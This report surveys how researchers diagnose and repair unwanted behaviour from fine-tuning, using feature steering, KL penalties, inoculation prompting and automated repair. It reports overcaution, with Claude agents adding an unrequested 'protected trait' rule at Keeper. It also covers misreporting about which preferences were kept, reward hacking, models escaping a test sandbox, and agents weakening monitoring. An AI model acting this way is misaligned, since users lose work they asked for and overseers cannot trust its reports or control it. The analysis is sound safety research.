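Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve features for differences and add a term to the training loss:

L = ‖(x₂ − x₁) − (D₂ − D₁)z′‖²,

where z′ contains only the reserved features. The crosscoder now has to reproduce the difference between the versions as well as the versions themselves, so it can't ignore a change just because it is small. The researchers tried this on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. They found a feature that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten, while the best of three older designs managed six.

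### Testing a feature as a cause

A high score shows that a feature differs between the versions, but not that it produces the behaviour. To find out, researchers change the feature while the model runs. If h is an activation and v is the feature's direction, with length 1, they can strengthen the feature or remove it:

strengthened: h′ = h + αv

removed: h′ = h − (v·h)v

The constant α sets the strength of the intervention, and v·h measures how much of the feature is already present. If removing the feature from the new version stops the behaviour, the behaviour depended on it. If strengthening the feature in the old version produces the behaviour, the feature can cause it without the rest of the fine-tuning.

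One of the ten models had learned from false documents that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model correctly rejected this claim. When Kassem and colleagues strengthened the feature that their crosscoder had ranked highly, the base model endorsed the claim, and the fine-tuned model started talking about oven temperatures in answer to unrelated questions. The result for the cat-loving model was weaker, because strengthening its feature made the base model express affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

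Pushing a model's activations hard enough in almost any direction will disturb the model, so these tests need a comparison direction. Minder and colleagues used the difference between the model's activations at two random places in ordinary chats. The model is more likely to use this direction than a purely random one, and pushing along a direction it makes little use of may do nothing. Replacing activations along these comparison directions had almost no effect in two of their three models. The effect was larger in the third, so they couldn't cleanly interpret one of their results for that model.

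The search also needs checking, since a method built to find small differences might find some that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues tested theirs on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the reserved features scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect on the model's behaviour.

That is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical copies have identical activations, whereas any real fine-tuning changes something. A harder test would use a version fine-tuned on harmless examples in the same format, like the secure-code model in the original work on emergent misalignment. A feature that appeared in both fine-tuned versions would probably reflect the format rather than the harm.

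### Inside emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the features behind emergent misalignment. As Kassem and colleagues describe the method, Wang's team ran a sparse autoencoder on a model before and after harmful training, then searched the roughly 1,000 features that had changed most. Some of these represented personas, or types of character, and changing them could control the misalignment. These persona features existed in the model before the harmful training, and the training made them reliably active.

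Kassem and colleagues found something similar in Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. One feature, which they label a toxic persona, responded most strongly to sexual role play, manipulation and cryptocurrency speculation. Strengthening such a feature made the base model misaligned. In a model trained only on bad medical advice, it often produced risky financial suggestions, so the feature was not specific to medicine. Weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned model, but by less than strengthening it had increased misalignment in the base model.

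A second feature controlled refusals. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless questions, and weakening it made them answer harmful ones. A developer who saw only that a fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers could confuse a change in this feature with a change in the first, although the two may need different repairs.

The team that made the bad-advice datasets took a more direct route. They already knew which behaviour they were looking for, so they collected aligned and misaligned answers and calculated

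v = (average activation for misaligned answers) − (average activation for aligned answers)

at each layer of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. When they added this direction to the original model at one of its middle layers, up to 50% of its answers became misaligned. They then tried removing the direction from models that were already misaligned.

| Model | Direction removed | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
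|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 9 adapters | Each layer's own direction | 11.25% | 0% |
| Medical advice, 9 adapters | One direction | 11.25% | 1% |
| Extreme sports, 336 adapters | One direction from the medical model | 20.2% | 4.5% |

The last row is the most important because the direction came from a model trained on different data with a much smaller add-on, yet removing it cut misalignment in the sports model by 78%. The two models must have something in common, but what they share doesn't account for all of the misalignment, since about a fifth remained.

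A simpler model, with a single rank-1 adapter, suggests that there is more than one direction for misalignment. If there were only one, the adapter's own direction b should have been close to v. But their cosine similarity was only 0.04, which means they were about 88 degrees apart, nearly a right angle, even though both can make the model misaligned.

The team found evidence for two explanations. The first is that the directions may share a small component that matters, along with a lot of noise. Removing v from b reduced misalignment by 30%, so the overlap has some effect. The second is that much of the adapter's effect doesn't come from the part of b that lies along v, because removing v from the model's activations at the same layer reduced misalignment by 76%.

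Pushes along the two directions near the middle of the model may also partly converge before it produces an answer. The team measured how each push changed later activations, and these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.42. If the pushes do converge, v is better understood as a point through which several causes pass than as the only thing training changed.

The nine-adapter model provides further evidence against a single switch. Two of its adapters seemed to specialise in bad medical advice and six in misalignment generally, so training had taught the model both a narrow behaviour and a broader one. These results support a shared tendency towards harmful answers, but they are also consistent with the overlapping features that other researchers propose.

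### Why real updates are harder to read

Nearly all these successes come from models trained on one narrow subject. A product update mixes many subjects and goals, and its traces may be much fainter. Minder and colleagues found that adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly weakened the push. With equal amounts of each, none of their agents averaged more than 2 out of 5. When they examined models after general chat training, which is much closer to what companies do, they found little or no trace.

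Some of the information survives this dilution. Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with activation differences on models trained on up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every mixture, and an agent given its word list also did better. A failed search may therefore mean that the method wasn't sensitive enough. But these models were trained on a single false subject mixed with ordinary text, and a real update may have hundreds of small changes.

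Both methods' hypotheses were also less accurate for the one real update in Kempf and colleagues' study, an update to Gemini. They averaged 63% and 72% accuracy, compared with more than 87% for the two fine-tuned test models. Since guessing between the two versions would give 50%, many of the differences must have been slight or inconsistent. The average hypothesis scored less than 3 out of 5 for interest, so a developer may have to read many hypotheses about tables and headings to find one that matters.

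A feature that appears in only one version may not be new, either. Barez and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept. A crosscoder may then assign the old direction to one version and the new direction to the other, even though both versions have the concept. They advise treating supposedly exclusive features as hypotheses. The same caution applies to claims that fine-tuning created an ability.

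Even a real feature that passes the causal tests doesn't explain the behaviour by itself. Its name is someone's summary of the texts that activate it most, and the texts summarised as "toxic persona" include cryptocurrency speculation as well as sexual role play. Strengthening a feature can also affect several others at once, so when doing so changes the behaviour, Barez and colleagues treat the result as evidence of influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

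To explain why training on bad medical advice made a model recommend crimes, researchers would have to show which training examples strengthened the feature, why it becomes active on unrelated questions, and how it then changes the answer. The first is feasible for some models. Repeating Xiao and Aranguri's retraining experiment with a persona feature would link that feature to the training data behind it.

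## Repairing the behaviour and testing the repair

A developer who knows or strongly suspects what caused a behaviour can choose among several repairs. Some can be applied to the running system within hours, while others need another training run.

| Repair | Speed | Main cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | Hours | May affect other answers | The trained habit |
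| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Loses everything good in the update | The data and rewards behind the fault |
| Filter | Days or weeks, if it needs a new classifier | Blocks harmless requests | The habit, wherever the filter misses it |
| Withdrawing the feature | Hours or days | Users lose the feature | Any habit that has spread beyond it |
| Removing a reward signal | Next training run | Loses what the reward was for | Habits already in the weights or saved data |
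| Filtering data | Next training run | Loses some useful examples | Whatever the filter can't recognise |
| Retraining | Weeks or more | Computing and new tests | Causes that nobody has identified |

Removing a reward or filtering data helps only later training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, so it still needed a prompt instruction against them.

A quick repair can suggest the wrong cause. After the first repair to GPT-4o, OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin wrote that its system prompt had caused "unintended behavior effects" and that the team had found an antidote (quoted in Willison, 2025). The old prompt did tell the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, but OpenAI later put most of the blame on training.

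When a model has learned to cheat, developers can change its training so that cheating is no longer rewarded. Xiaomi's MiMo models sometimes passed software-repair tasks by finding the published fix and copying it. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers changed how they prepared the training environments, searched them for loopholes and audited the training throughout. They also added examples in which the model reflects on its faulty reasoning and continues honestly, which they report improved its alignment.

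### Suppressing a behaviour or removing its cause

A repair may only suppress a behaviour, leaving the model able to produce it under the right conditions. The simplest test is to remove the repair, for example by deleting an added instruction or switching off a filter. If the behaviour returns, the cause is still there. That may be acceptable in one product, but the behaviour will reappear in any other product that uses the model without the repair.

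A developer can't easily remove extra training, so they have to vary the inputs. They can reword the prompts, make some of them resemble the training data that produced the behaviour, and ask about other subjects.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that ordinary test questions can miss misaligned behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

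They found the same problem after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when they asked for answers as Python strings, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Developers therefore shouldn't assume their model is safe because their data contains less insecure code than the 75% threshold that Wang and colleagues found.

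Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the questions in Python format, or about 10 in 2,400. Without that format, it gave roughly one.

Dubiński and colleagues also retested the models trained to write insecure code for teaching purposes. These models had seemed safe in the original experiment, but when the questions mentioned preparing class materials, GPT-4.1's misalignment rose from near zero to 7.1%, though GPT-4o's reached only 0.3%. The GPT-4.1 result supports the referee's suspicion that the teaching request merely kept the effects of training from spreading to other contexts.

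### Keeping a model close to its base

It is better to prevent a side effect during training than to hide it later. One way is to penalise the model for moving away from its base on general prompts, as Soligo, Turner and colleagues did to stop bad medical advice from spreading to other subjects:

L = L_task + β·KL(new, base)

L_task is the usual loss on the fine-tuning examples, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' predictions. For one position in a text it is

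KL(new, base) = Σ p_new(v) ln[p_new(v) / p_base(v)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. It is zero if the two versions agree. The developer averages it over many positions in ordinary requests that have nothing to do with the task. With the penalty's weight β at zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning, and if β is very large the model hardly changes.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If fine-tuning raises the probability of one from 50% to 60%, the divergence is 0.02. If it raises the probability from 1% to 50%, the divergence is 1.61, about 80 times as much. The penalty is therefore small for slight shifts in probability but large when the fine-tuned model often produces outputs that the base model almost never produced.

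A penalty on general prompts leaves the model free to change its answers to the task, while a penalty on the fine-tuning examples opposes those changes. The penalty also works only while it is in force. The narrowly misaligned medical model became generally misaligned when training continued without it.

### Five defences compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared several defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. The conference abstract lists four, and the full paper adds inoculation prompting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then asked the models unrelated questions. They also checked whether each defence interfered with harmless learning.

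- The KL penalty used the fine-tuning examples, not general prompts.
- A second penalty, called LDIFS, applied to changes in the model's intermediate results.
- Preventive steering added an "evil" direction to the intermediate results during training, so that the model had less need to learn it, and removed it afterwards.
- Interleaving mixed in 5% extra harmless examples, chosen either at random or by a score.
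- Inoculation prompting told the model during training that it was an evil, malicious assistant.

The first column of results gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average across the four harmful datasets. The algebra task swapped the meanings of the arithmetic operators. The last column gives a smaller model's accuracy after reinforcement learning on school maths.

| Defence | Misaligned answers | Swapped algebra | School maths |
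|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0% | 87.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 29.4% | Not reported |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2% | 28.5% | 91.3% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.1% | Not reported |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 91.0% |

The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the swapped algebra at all. We would expect this from a penalty on the training examples, because the base model gave almost no probability to the right answers. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew. Preventive steering worked very well against misalignment but failed badly in reinforcement learning, where accuracy fell below the 66.3% the model started with.

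Kaczér and colleagues prefer the selected examples. They score each harmless answer by how much worse deliberately misaligned models predict it than the aligned model does:

s = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents very low losses from dominating. They then drop refusals, which had made the model's answers less coherent. Even so, about 13% of the resulting model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 1% under the KL penalty.

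Except for school maths, each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The preferred defence also dilutes bad data with good, and that kind of repair left GPT-4o misaligned in Python format. A developer who uses this defence should test the model with cues from the bad data.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the flawed training examples but adds an instruction that asks for the flaw, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. Two teams introduced the method at about the same time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals.

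The method seems to work because the instruction leaves the model less to learn. With a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the target token, training pushes up that token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.10, so training moves the model much less towards speaking Spanish everywhere.

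Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards, although the correlation was noisy. Tan and colleagues found that a similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the flaw gave no protection. A safety-trained model can also refuse such prompts. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts often failed to draw out the harmful behaviour, and the researchers tried ten rewordings before settling on one about a "villainous and wicked advisor".

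MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking by training models in coding environments where cheating earned a high reward. The models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that a system prompt describing the cheating as acceptable stopped this wider misbehaviour more reliably than the other remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tried, though the models still cheated.

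Jose and Stastny replicated the result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time, but those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same for misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues, however, found no measurable benefit on the models they tested, so the method's effectiveness may depend on the model or the set-up.

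In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two smaller Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it. The method seems to have worked when the instruction was absent, but the cheating could still be triggered. Dubiński and colleagues found a worse case when they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the models rarely or never said they were Hitler. With the training instruction, they nearly always did, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the persona.

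Training a model on its own answers reduces this problem. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 11.6% of the time after training on its own output, and 21.6% after training on another model's. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, so inoculation may leave fewer triggers when used with it.

Another approach is to make the trigger harder to find. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the English instruction with an invented token and removed that token before release. The method worked for reward hacking but failed for flattery and harassment, and they concluded that it hides the behaviour instead of deleting it.

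Flattery is particularly hard to repair because the model has to give a correct answer in its place. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested maths questions in which the user proposes a wrong answer. Placing the instruction after the user's message cut agreement by an average of 20.9 percentage points, but the model genuinely corrected the user less than 0.6% of the time. It often refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's mistake, so a developer who measured only agreement would have thought the repair had worked.

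The choice of control also matters, because even an arbitrary fixed prompt can make whatever the model learns depend on that prompt, as Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. An unwanted behaviour may then seem to disappear only because the test lacks the prompt, and a useful skill may weaken for the same reason. Rewording the prompt during training reduced this effect.

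### Automated repair

Trying all these repairs takes researchers a lot of time. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an Anthropic test of whether AI agents could do the work. For each of ten known problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

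The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks. The score for each was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to 100% that it closed, so a rise from 40% to 70% scored one half. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. The evaluators also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

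The leading method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Repairs optimised for a single benchmark didn't generalise, which is a warning for human developers too.

On the seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed repairs, the best automated method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The conditions were unequal, and Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents got a score after every attempt, and their final figure was the best of roughly 150 scores, which favours lucky results. The experiment shows that agents can search through many repairs cheaply, at about $4 per agent-hour, but not that they have better ideas than people.

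Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts for cheating. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method.

The agents also need a benchmark, so they can't search for a repair to a problem that nobody knows how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that where people can't easily check agents' research, it may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

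### Tests to keep, and repairs that cause new faults

After a repair, the developer should save its tests and run them on every later version, because further training can undo it. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their repairs survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The saved set should include:

- the prompts that first revealed the fault, with and without any patch
- rewordings, including cues from the training data and the opposite of any training instruction
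- questions on other subjects
- harmless tasks that the repair might disrupt
- some questions that the people or agents making the repair never see.

The tests should record whether the old behaviour has gone and what has replaced it. They should also cover unrelated risks, because Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation sometimes made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

A repair can make the fault worse. Jose and Stastny tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find loopholes. When questioned, the model endorsed this view. But after the same reinforcement learning, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, while cheating models that had not seen the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. It also learned more quickly how to cheat.

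Other repairs cause trouble only when someone changes another part of the system. Dubiński and colleagues instructed inoculated GPT-4.1 models, in the system prompt, not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". xAI blamed similar wording for Grok's hateful replies. The original GPT-4.1 stayed well behaved with this prompt, but the inoculated models gave misaligned answers at an especially high rate. A developer who added such a line months after the repair could stop the harmful answers by deleting it, and so might never suspect that the earlier training was involved.

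## Why some behaviour stays unexplained

A developer can follow every step of a diagnosis and still not learn why a model did something. Even specialists are often wrong about what training will do. Soligo, Turner and colleagues cite a pre-registered survey, one whose plan the researchers recorded in advance, in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues called the spread of this misalignment predictable, but only after others had reported it. Their account would be more convincing if it correctly predicted which new datasets would cause broad misalignment before anyone trained a model on them.

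### Many small causes

Sometimes there may be no main cause to find. OpenAI suspects that several changes together made GPT-4o flatter its users, and a large update can contain many more. Suppose 20 features of the training each add c to the logarithm of the odds of an unwanted behaviour. Together they multiply the odds by

e^(20c).

With c = 0.15, a behaviour that used to appear in 1% of answers now appears in 17%. Removing any one of the 20 features lowers the rate only to 15%. The developer needs about 5,200 independent prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

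Running test prompts costs little, but each version of the model also needs its own training run. Testing all 20 features with three random seeds each, plus three runs of the full version, takes 63 runs. The developer would then know that each feature contributes slightly, which doesn't suggest an obvious fix. Once a rollback has restored the product, a company has little commercial reason to pay for these runs. When OpenAI reran training to diagnose a problem, it did so for GPT-5.4 Instant but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Outsiders can't retrain a closed model at all.

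### One result with several explanations

Without such experiments, several causes can fit the same result. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs. Most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping the sandbox. The table shows the share of scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox, as Help Net Security reports it. It also shows the results of the separate audit of evaluation awareness that cheema quotes.

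| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Awareness affected a choice, according to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 may have learned to stay inside the sandbox, or it may have recognised more often that it was being tested. Opus 5.5 left the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5.1, although the two scored almost the same for awareness of being tested, so an improvement this large probably doesn't require greater awareness. But the audit used different scenarios, and a model may find some tests easier to recognise than others. Anthropic accepts that the models' suspicion of being tested makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

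Examining a model's internals explains only some of its unexpected behaviour. In the audit, a transcript scored 2 to 5 if the evidence of awareness was weak, or if awareness was present but unconnected to anything the model did. The first case could mean that the tools missed something, while the second suggests that awareness made no difference. The published percentages count only scores of 6 or more, so readers can't tell the two cases apart. Explanations of better-understood behaviour are also incomplete. For instance, removing one internal direction from a misaligned model left about a fifth of its misalignment unexplained.

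### The complaints about Claude in November 2026

All these difficulties arose in a dispute over whether Claude was secretly sabotaging its users' projects. Many complaints concerned machine learning. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, writes that he had seen only screenshots and hearsay, with no full traces or reproducible experiments.

The most detailed evidence came from Keeper, a matchmaking company that uses AI. Its founder, Jake Kozloski, had Google's Gemini 4 Neon audit Keeper's code for sabotage by Anthropic's models. An engineer then compiled a timeline from Claude's work logs, company messages and the code history, and Neon summarised it. Freedom Bunker reports the main events.

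| Date | What happened, according to Keeper |
|---|---|
| October 15 | An engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks, including skin tone. |
| October 20 | Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep every preference unless it reduced accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within about 90 minutes, one helper agent had shelved ethnicity as a "protected trait" and another had added skin tone. |
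| October 22 | Claude told the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Its review agent later recommended that a person decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted them. |
| November 19 | Claude drafted a message that every preference was in use. Eleven minutes later, it noted that one in seven sampled members had no usable preferences about looks. |
| November 20 | Another agent applied the rule to a new task. |

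Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. In nearly a quarter of these cases, the code also discarded other traits. For example, a member who wanted "light skin and blue eyes" lost the preference for blue eyes too. The rule also removed preferences about features that Keeper's model didn't track, such as freckles.

The logs are good evidence that Claude's agents broke an instruction and that some of their reports were wrong, but weaker evidence of secrecy. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude had told the engineer on October 22 that "the fix drops those preferences". A one-line note also accompanied the code when it went for review. Kozloski answered that nobody had requested the rule, and that no person read every line at a company producing about a million lines of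 code a week.

Other users reported similar trouble. Youssof Al Toukhi, a game developer, said that Claude had treated a four-day-old draft consultation paper as law and broken advertisement tracking for 60% of his test players. Astropulse, who makes image models for pixel art, said that a model built with Claude's help still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Neon produced clean pictures after 4,000. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus replied that the Neon session had started from Claude's work, so the comparison wasn't side by side.

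Some of the audits got the answer their instructions suggested. Kozloski told Neon to check for sabotage. A developer called Wappy told it to find "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and it classed 142 of 413 code changes by Opus as "security theater". We can't interpret that 34% without knowing what share of changes by people or other models Neon would have classed the same way. A fairer audit would mix code from several authors, hide their names and use a neutral instruction.

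### Anthropic's denial and the limits it disclosed

Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He blamed "overcaution", in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too rigidly. According to Infobae, Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own internal work. Anthropic suggested that users have Claude review its rules and delete those it no longer needs. The company was working on a fix but gave no date, and it asked affected users for their session identifiers to examine each case.

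Many developers found the denial hard to believe because Anthropic had secretly limited Fable 5's help with AI research for two days in June. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, asked for independent audits.

Anthropic had also openly limited the newer model. It said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which Breunig quotes, that it had taken steps during training to limit the skills most likely to accelerate AI development. These skills include improving language model architecture and optimising kernels, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips. In these areas, Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5.

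The company said it had made sure the training didn't affect related skills, such as agentic coding and traditional machine-learning research. It also said it doesn't alter these skills while the model is serving users, though a few topics trigger a visible fallback to Opus 5.

### Why a model's confession proves little

One user pressed Claude about Keeper until it wrote, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop". Claude added that it could neither confirm nor rule out a motive. Breunig points out that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even when it has made a good choice, and suggests testing this by pretending to be angry after a model has done excellent work.

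The value of an apology as evidence depends on how much likelier it is after sabotage than after honest work:

new odds = old odds × P(apology after sabotage) / P(apology after honest work).

If a model apologises 98% of the time after sabotage and 95% of the time after honest work, an apology raises the odds of sabotage by only about 3%. Someone who thought sabotage 20% likely before seeing the apology should now think it 20.5% likely.

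Anthropic's researchers had the same problem when they interviewed Mythos 5.2. In the system card, which Breunig quotes, they report that every response endorsing the company's constitution for Claude included a warning not to trust the endorsement, because the model had trained on that document. The warning is also a self-report, so it is weak evidence that training shaped the endorsement. Some answers about the model's welfare repeated wording from the internet almost exactly, which is better evidence of training's influence because researchers could check the answers against the text.

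Asking a model why it did something can still be useful. Breunig says the question often uncovers a stray piece of context from hundreds of lines earlier. A developer can look for that passage in the transcript, delete it and run the task again. If the behaviour stops across repeated runs, those runs, rather than the model's answer, are the evidence that the passage caused it.

### Four explanations for the complaints

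The complaints don't all need the same explanation. These four make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard acting while the model serves users | Trouble on flagged topics, even in short sessions | Rerun saved sessions on the same weights with the safeguard off |
| A limit added in training | Weakness at certain AI research tasks in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whatever the safeguard settings | Compare the finished model with a copy trained without the limit |
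| Rules the model makes for itself | Trouble in long tasks on any subject, starting when a rule appears in the notes | Restart from a saved point with and without the rule |
| Ordinary error | Similar mistakes in other companies' models, with no consistent aim | Give several models the same tasks and have reviewers judge the work without knowing which model did it |

A serving-time safeguard is a poor explanation for Keeper. Anthropic had withdrawn the hidden limits four months earlier, and they had applied to building frontier language models, not to a dating service. Such a safeguard is still a possible explanation for machine-learning projects, since only Anthropic can see everything that happens to a request. Outsiders could give the model the same task twice, once described as part of a language model and once with neutral names. A much better result with neutral names would suggest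 that the description matters, but it wouldn't show that a safeguard was the cause, because a trained limit might also respond to the description.

The limit in Fable 5.2 can't explain what happened at Keeper, because the agent deleted the preferences on October 22 and Anthropic didn't release Fable 5.2 until November 9. The code change lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author, and that model lacked the new training limit. Anthropic has also reported overcaution in Opus 5.5, which counts against the limit as a general explanation.

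The limit could explain some complaints about Fable 5.2 itself. Breunig cites a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. But a model can be weak at a task without damaging the work. Independent testers should still check Anthropic's claim that related skills are unaffected, because narrow training often has wider effects.

In *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, Kowalski (2026) writes that, according to the system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A user whose project stalled like this might well suspect sabotage. But the figure is second-hand, and its meaning depends on the tasks in the tests. A trained limit, too much caution or misjudgement could each make a model stop early. If Opus 5.5 quit about as often on the same tests, the new limit would probably not be the cause.

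Self-made rules are the explanation that best fits Keeper's logs. One agent created a category of protected traits, another extended it, and a later agent carried it into a new task. In a similar case that Wappy described, earlier Claude sessions wrote limits into the code and later sessions treated them as fixed. Self-made rules would also explain why long projects are affected most. If each step had a 0.2% chance of adding a needless rule and no rule was ever removed, the chance of having at least one would be 4% after 20 steps and 45% after 300.

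The explanation covers how a rule survives but not why the model chose it. Breunig expects Claude to fall back on its training in matters such as privacy and regulation, and the idea of a protected trait could have come from that training. Self-made rules also don't explain why Claude told people that the preferences were still in use. That could have been an ordinary error, if the agent writing the message didn't know what the agent fixing the code had done.

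There is plenty of evidence of ordinary error. Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise described in the system card, according to a passage quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The failures included citing barely relevant literature and overestimating how new an idea was. Although biology has its own safeguards, these errors don't look like deliberate obstruction.

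Breunig had a similar problem in his own experiments. If he made an offhand remark, Claude might change several variables in the next run without telling him. He saw the same with GPT and GLM models, and even with models stripped of their guardrails. He argues that developers train models to act without constantly asking permission, so users who disagree with an unannounced choice may see it as sabotage.

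The most likely explanation for Keeper's case is that an agent made up its own rule and the agents communicated poorly. Keeper could test this by restoring the project to its state just before the first agent used the "protected trait" label and running it 20 times with the original instructions. Keeper could then repeat the test with an explicit order to keep skin tone, and again with another company's model. If the rule appeared only with Claude, something in Claude's training would be a likely cause. If it appeared with both models, the instructions or the harness would deserve more attention. Astropulse's case is harder to judge without the full sessions.

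### Other open cases, and what partial explanations can do

Three other cases from the autumn remain open. In October 2026 Cohere, an AI company, reported that a Qwen model had attempted a data transfer that nobody had requested. Repeating the task with another model in the same harness, and with the same Qwen model in another harness, would help show where the behaviour came from. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. In October OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for agents weakening its internal monitoring.

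Investigators have traced other strange behaviour to specific causes, so cases like these don't show that models are beyond understanding. Anthropic traced foreign characters in Claude's English answers to misconfigured servers. Xiao and Aranguri identified training examples that made a model comply with harmful requests, and retraining without them cut its harmful answers by more than half.

Incomplete explanations have also led to useful repairs. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins without measuring how much of the habit it had caused. Breunig has only a theory about why models silently change his experiments, but he largely solved the problem by instructing them to keep the variables fixed and try one thing at a time.
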